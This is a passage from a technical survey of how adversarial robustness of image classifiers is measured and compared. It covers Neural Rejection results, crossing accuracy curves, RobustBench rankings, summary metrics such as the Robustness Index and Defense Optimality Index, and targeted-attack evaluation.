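The group renamed the defence Neural Rejection and tested it several more times. The most detailed results are in Sotgiu's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2023). The table gives the lower of the accuracies under two white-box attacks, only one of which searches over step sizes.

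| Images | ℓ2 budget | Undefended network | Neural Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 20% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 38% | 43% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 1.0 | 23% | 41% |

The ImageNet test is the closest to the iCub system because it uses a version of the same network, AlexNet. Rejection added 18 points there but only 5 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the result depended heavily on the attack. Accuracy was 60% when the attack searched over step sizes and 82% when it did not.

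Sotgiu also ran attacks from AutoAttack, with similarly uneven results. On a set of animal photographs, untargeted Auto-PGD reduced one version of the defended model to 58.5% accuracy, while targeted Auto-PGD left it at 96.8%. On CIFAR-100, the targeted attack was stronger and reduced the defended model to 24.5%, only about three points above the undefended model's 21.6% under the same attack.

Pintor and colleagues found a possible reason for the 96.8% when they attacked Deep Neural Rejection, the successor to this defence. Deep Neural Rejection applies the same idea to several layers of the network. Far from the training data, all the SVM scores are nearly equal. One of the Auto-PGD objectives divides by a difference between scores, so it no longer usefully guides the search there.

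Their repaired attack left the successor with 3% accuracy. They did not test Neural Rejection itself, but the successor had done slightly better than Neural Rejection in the group's own comparison, so a similar attack might well lower the figures in the table too. Sotgiu concludes that an attacker with full knowledge can fool every defence in the thesis by adapting the attack and making larger changes. None of these later tests used the iCub images or plotted a target-class rate.

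## Comparing models by their curves

To compare two models, a tester plots both accuracy curves on the same axes, using the same inputs, the same norm and equally thorough attacks. The choice then takes three steps:

1. Mark the range of budgets that attackers could plausibly have in the application.
2. If one curve lies above the other throughout that range, choose that model. It is the more robust one under this attack.
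3. If the curves cross inside the range, decide which side of the crossing matters more.

A crossing outside the range makes no difference to the choice. For target-class curves, the lower curve is the better one.

Two curves can also cross unnoticed between the tested budgets. Accuracy under a perfect attack never rises with the budget, so one check can often rule this out. If model A's accuracy at 8/255 is higher than model B's at 4/255, A is ahead at every budget in between. Otherwise, the tester needs to measure both models at another budget in that range.

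### Crossings in published results

The curve of a model trained against attacks nearly always crosses the curve of a model trained without them. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, includes an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Of the 98 defended models on the leaderboard, 95 are less accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered images but still above zero at 8/255, so their curves must cross its curve.

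The curves of defended models can also cross. PGD-AT is more accurate than TRADES without an attack (87.3% against 84.9%), but TRADES is more accurate at a budget of 8/255 (56.8% against 48.3% under one white-box attack). In tests by Dong and colleagues, the order reverses again between 0.05 and 0.15. The first reversal is well established. Stronger attacks have since lowered both accuracies at 8/255, but TRADES is still more accurate on RobustBench (53.08% against 44.04%). The second is less certain because Dong and colleagues used the same attack settings for every model, and at large budgets those settings may work better against one model than the other.

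In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) looked at 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a few budgets and five for a wide range. To show what a single budget can hide, they tested small CIFAR-10 networks from other researchers at three common ℓ∞ budgets. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies.

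| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (on attacked images) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Adversarial training that also widens the margin around each image | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin training for several norms at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. A paper that tested at only one perturbation size could have presented it as the best method or the worst, depending on the size.

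Testing at several budgets helps, but the ranking of two classifiers can still depend on which budgets are tested. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two sets of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every budget in the first set and the other does better at every budget in the second.

They also suggest that training may overfit to the budget used for testing. If a method moves the boundary between classes to just over 0.1 away from most images, the model does well at 0.1 but fails at slightly larger budgets. Two of their curves, for models trained at 0.1 on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, bend at about that budget. The bends only hint at overfitting, but a test at 0.1 alone would not have shown them.

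In the largest comparison, Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models at ten budgets each. Under ℓ2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the budget changed. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Ranks exaggerate the instability somewhat, because accuracies are often close together near the ends of the curves, where a difference of a few images out of 1,000 can move a model several places.

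### Rankings under different norms

Changing the norm can reorder models even more than changing the budget. Scionis and colleagues rank models by a score for the whole curve, and the CIFAR-10 model they place first under ℓ∞ comes 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. ImageNet rankings vary less, with the same three models in the top four under every norm.

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) give part of the explanation in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve along the budget axis, by an amount that differs between classifiers. Suppose two linear classifiers receive 100 input values and have identical ℓ2 curves, but one relies on a single value and the other gives all 100 equal weight. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all 100 values at once, so the second classifier fails at a tenth of the budget needed to defeat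 the first. For classifiers with curved boundaries, the curve's shape can also change.

### Reducing a curve to one number

Ranking models requires a single number for each, and different ways of computing that number can put different models first. Suppose model V is 90% accurate without an attack and loses ten percentage points for every 1/255 of budget, while model W starts at 70% and loses five. Their curves cross at 4/255, where both are 50% accurate.

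| Summary | V | W | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 2/255 | 70% | 60% | V |
| Accuracy at 8/255 | 10% | 30% | W |
| Median distance | 4/255 | 4/255 | tie |
| Average accuracy from 0 to 4/255 | 70% | 60% | V |
| Average accuracy from 0 to 8/255 | 50% | 50% | tie |
| Average accuracy from 0 to 16/255 | 25% | 31% | W |
| Average distance | 4.05/255 | 4.9/255 | W |

The areas under the two curves are equal between 0 and 8/255, although V leads by 20 points at one end of the range and W leads by 20 at the other. Extending the range would put one model ahead, and shortening it would put the other ahead.

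Accuracy at a reference budget is the easiest of these numbers to interpret. But it and the median distance each describe only one point on the curve, so even together they can miss a place where two models' curves cross. In the results of Dong and colleagues, TRADES does better than PGD-AT on both numbers under every white-box attack listed, so a reader of that table would not suspect that PGD-AT is more accurate at a budget of 0.15.

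### The Robustness Index

The average accuracy over a range has recently acquired a name, the Robustness Index (RI), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026). The formula is

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε_max,

where Acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack at budget ε. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, estimate it from ten budgets, joining the points with straight lines. They warn that two values are comparable only if ε_max is the same, as the example with V and W shows.

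The index is also only as reliable as the attack used to compute it. Rajhans and Khawarev tested a phishing-website detector built from decision trees. Its index was about 0.98 under the ZOO attack but about 0.36 under Square Attack. ZOO estimates gradients by changing each input value slightly, but such a small change rarely crosses a threshold in the trees, so most of its estimates were zero.

They found a subtler case with a neural network for the same task. The index was 0.61 under a single-step attack but 0.73 under PGD, which takes ten steps and should be stronger. They attribute this to the step size. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.1 from its starting point, but the largest budget was 0.30.

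RI gives every budget from zero to ε_max the same weight, but a tester who knows more about the attackers can choose better weights. Suppose attackers alter a fraction a of all inputs, always with a budget of 8/255. V's overall accuracy is then (90 − 80a)% and W's is (70 − 40a)%. W is the better choice only if attackers alter more than half of the inputs, unless a mistake under attack does more harm than an ordinary one.

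### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues wanted a ranking that needs no reference budget. Their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) compares each model with an imaginary one that is as robust on every input as the best model in the pool. For each input, they take the largest distance that any model achieves, where a model's distance is the smallest successful change that the attacks found. The curve drawn from these distances is the defence frontier, and

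DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier.

Suppose model A has distances of 6 and 2 on two inputs, and model B has 3 and 4. The frontier distances are 6 and 4, which average 5. Since the area under a curve equals the average distance, A scores 4/5 = 0.80 and B scores 3.5/5 = 0.70. Adding a third model with distances of 2 and 8 raises the frontier average to 7 and lowers the scores of A and B to 0.57 and 0.50.

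The scores therefore depend on the pool, so Scionis and colleagues have published a fixed one. The order of A and B does not depend on the pool, because the index divides every area by the same number. DOI in effect ranks models by their average distance, so it would place W ahead of V. It avoids the choice of a budget only by weighting all budgets equally, including those that no attacker may ever use.

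The effect of DOI on a ranking depends on the norm. In the CIFAR-10 results that Scionis and colleagues report, no model moves more than two places under ℓ∞ when models are ranked by DOI instead of by accuracy at 8/255. Under ℓ2, a model trained with ℓ1 attacks is 14th by accuracy at the customary budget of 0.5 but third by DOI. Seventeen of the 20 models are still at least 58% accurate at 0.5, so that budget tests only the upper part of their curves.

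### What averages reward

An average distance can rise because of inputs that were already safe. Increasing one image's distance from 20/255 to 40/255 raises the average as much as increasing four images' distances from zero to 5/255 each, although the four images may matter more.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a similar average had misdirected research on randomized smoothing. This defence classifies many noisy copies of an input and outputs the most common answer. The more often the copies agree, the larger the radius around the input within which a proof guarantees that the answer cannot change. Researchers had ranked models by the average of these radii. Of ten papers that modified the model and claimed a new best result, seven relied on this average without showing an improvement at every radius. Sun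 and colleagues examined several leading training methods and found that all of them did better than simple training with noise only on easy inputs, and did worse on hard ones.

They also prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any average radius, given enough noisy copies. Such a classifier can also score well on the area under an ordinary accuracy curve. For example, a ten-class classifier that always answers "dog" is right on 10% of a balanced test set, whatever the attacker does. Over ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 1, the area under its curve is 0.1, or about 25/255, more than five times the average distance of V or W. If the range stops at 8/255, however, its average accuracy is 10%, compared with 50% for V and W.

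This is a good reason to average over a limited, realistic range of budgets rather than all of them. The tester should choose the range before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards could favour a particular model.

### The debate over fixed-budget leaderboards

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) argue for ranking models at one budget. All models are tested on the same task, with a budget small enough that the correct answer should not change. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves, so differences between research groups' own tests do not affect the ranking. They exclude models with random outputs or unusable gradients, because no standard attack tests those reliably. They also criticise an earlier benchmark for using excessively large changes to the inputs, and a curve that extends to very large budgets can have the same fault.

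Supporters of curves dispute the choice of budget. Risse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody has justified the customary values. Croce and colleagues do give a reason, which is that perturbations within the budget don't change the correct answer, but this sets only an upper limit. Most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable at a budget of about 0.2, so this reason does not explain why the budget should be 8/255 (about 0.03) instead of 4/255 or 16/255.

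The argument that whole curves take too much computation has weakened. For the strongest CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested under ℓ∞, AutoAttack needed about 6,700 queries per image at 8/255 alone. Their smallest combination of attacks produces a whole curve with 4,000 queries per image, and its accuracies at 8/255 were within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack's for these models.

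A single public number gives other researchers a clear target to attack, an advantage that is hard to reproduce with curves. In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table of April 2026, the top-ranked model has 73.71% accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% without an attack. The runner-up has a higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but an attack designed for its defence lowered this to 73.10%. The same happened in the CIFAR-100 table, where the leader has 42.67% and the runner-up fell from 44.78% to 42.25%.

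*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) summarises all four of the leaderboard's tables for small adversarial changes. The last column compares each defended model's accuracy on unaltered images with that of an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

| Leaderboard | Models | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy under attack | Average loss against an ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
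| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Bunzel argues that papers on robust models rarely report how much clean accuracy these models lose compared with ordinary ones, so a buyer cannot tell whether a clean accuracy of 84% reflects a loss of two points or ten. The figures are approximate because about half of the comparisons use a related architecture instead of the same one. A tester can show the loss directly by adding the curve of an ordinary model with the same architecture to the plot.

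A fixed budget works well for tracking progress in training methods, at least under ℓ∞, where the ranking of CIFAR-10 models barely depends on how the curve is summarized. It is a poor substitute for the full curve when choosing a model to deploy, because attackers may have a different budget. A leaderboard could support both uses by ranking models at its reference budget and also publishing the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found for each image, so that anyone could draw the curve.

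### Rejecting a candidate early

A tester who already has a good model often only wants to know whether a new one is worth considering. Scionis and colleagues propose an early-rejection rule that suits this case. The tester drops the candidate if its curve after 4,000 queries per image already lies below the established model's curve after 12,000, since further queries can only lower the candidate's curve. If the curves overlap or cross, the tester continues the candidate's run to 8,000 or 12,000 queries and compares again.

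In their example, the established model is the CIFAR-10 model with the highest DOI under ℓ∞, and the candidate's training covered three norms. At 8/255, the candidate's accuracy is 36.0% after 4,000 queries, while the established model's is 66.7% after 12,000. The candidate's curve is also lower at all the other budgets, so the remaining 8,000 queries could not change the decision.

The rule can justify rejecting a candidate but never accepting one, since a curve that looks better under an attack that uses little compute may fall under a stronger attack. Comparing the areas under the curves instead of the whole curves is riskier, because a candidate with a smaller area may still perform better at the small budgets that matter most to the buyer.

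The rule is reversed for target-class curves, because more computation can only raise the rate. A tester can drop a candidate if its target-class curve after an attack that uses little computation already lies above the established model's curve after a thorough attack.

### Ranking models by target-class curves

The summaries above all describe untargeted attacks. Göpfert and colleagues left targeted attacks to future work when they proposed robustness curves, and Risse and colleagues and Scionis and colleagues define their curves for any misclassification. Dong and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, but their table of median distances and accuracies for CIFAR-10 covers only untargeted ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used the closest thing to a targeted summary, the size of change at which 90% of targeted attacks succeed.

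For targeted attacks, a tester could report the target-class rate at a reference budget, the median targeted distance, or the average target-class rate (lower is better) over a range of budgets. A ten-class model has ten target-class curves, so a ranking should include the highest rate for any single target as well as the average.

Ranking models only by their accuracy under untargeted attacks can give the wrong order for targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular answer. As an invented example, suppose two face recognition models are tested on photographs of people other than the administrator, under attacks with the same budget.

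| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under an untargeted attack | 60% | 50% |
| Target-class rate, with the administrator as target | 25% | 5% |

A leaderboard would rank J first, but an intruder who wants the administrator's access is five times as likely to succeed against J. The type of attack matters in practice too. When Gowal and colleagues compared two ImageNet models, one was clearly stronger against random targets but no better when any error counted.

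Overall accuracy also doesn't show which classes are easy to attack. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied widely between the ten CIFAR-10 classes and was especially low for deer under ℓ∞ attacks. An attacker who starts from a deer image is therefore more likely to succeed than the average suggests.

An untargeted result sets an upper bound on the success rate for every target class. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies 2,629 of the 10,000 test images at 8/255. If AutoAttack found nearly all possible errors, an attacker could move at most about 29% of the 9,000 images from other classes into any one target class. For TRADES, the bound is about 52%. The actual rates could be anywhere below these bounds, so the leading model may still be easier than TRADES to push towards a particular class.
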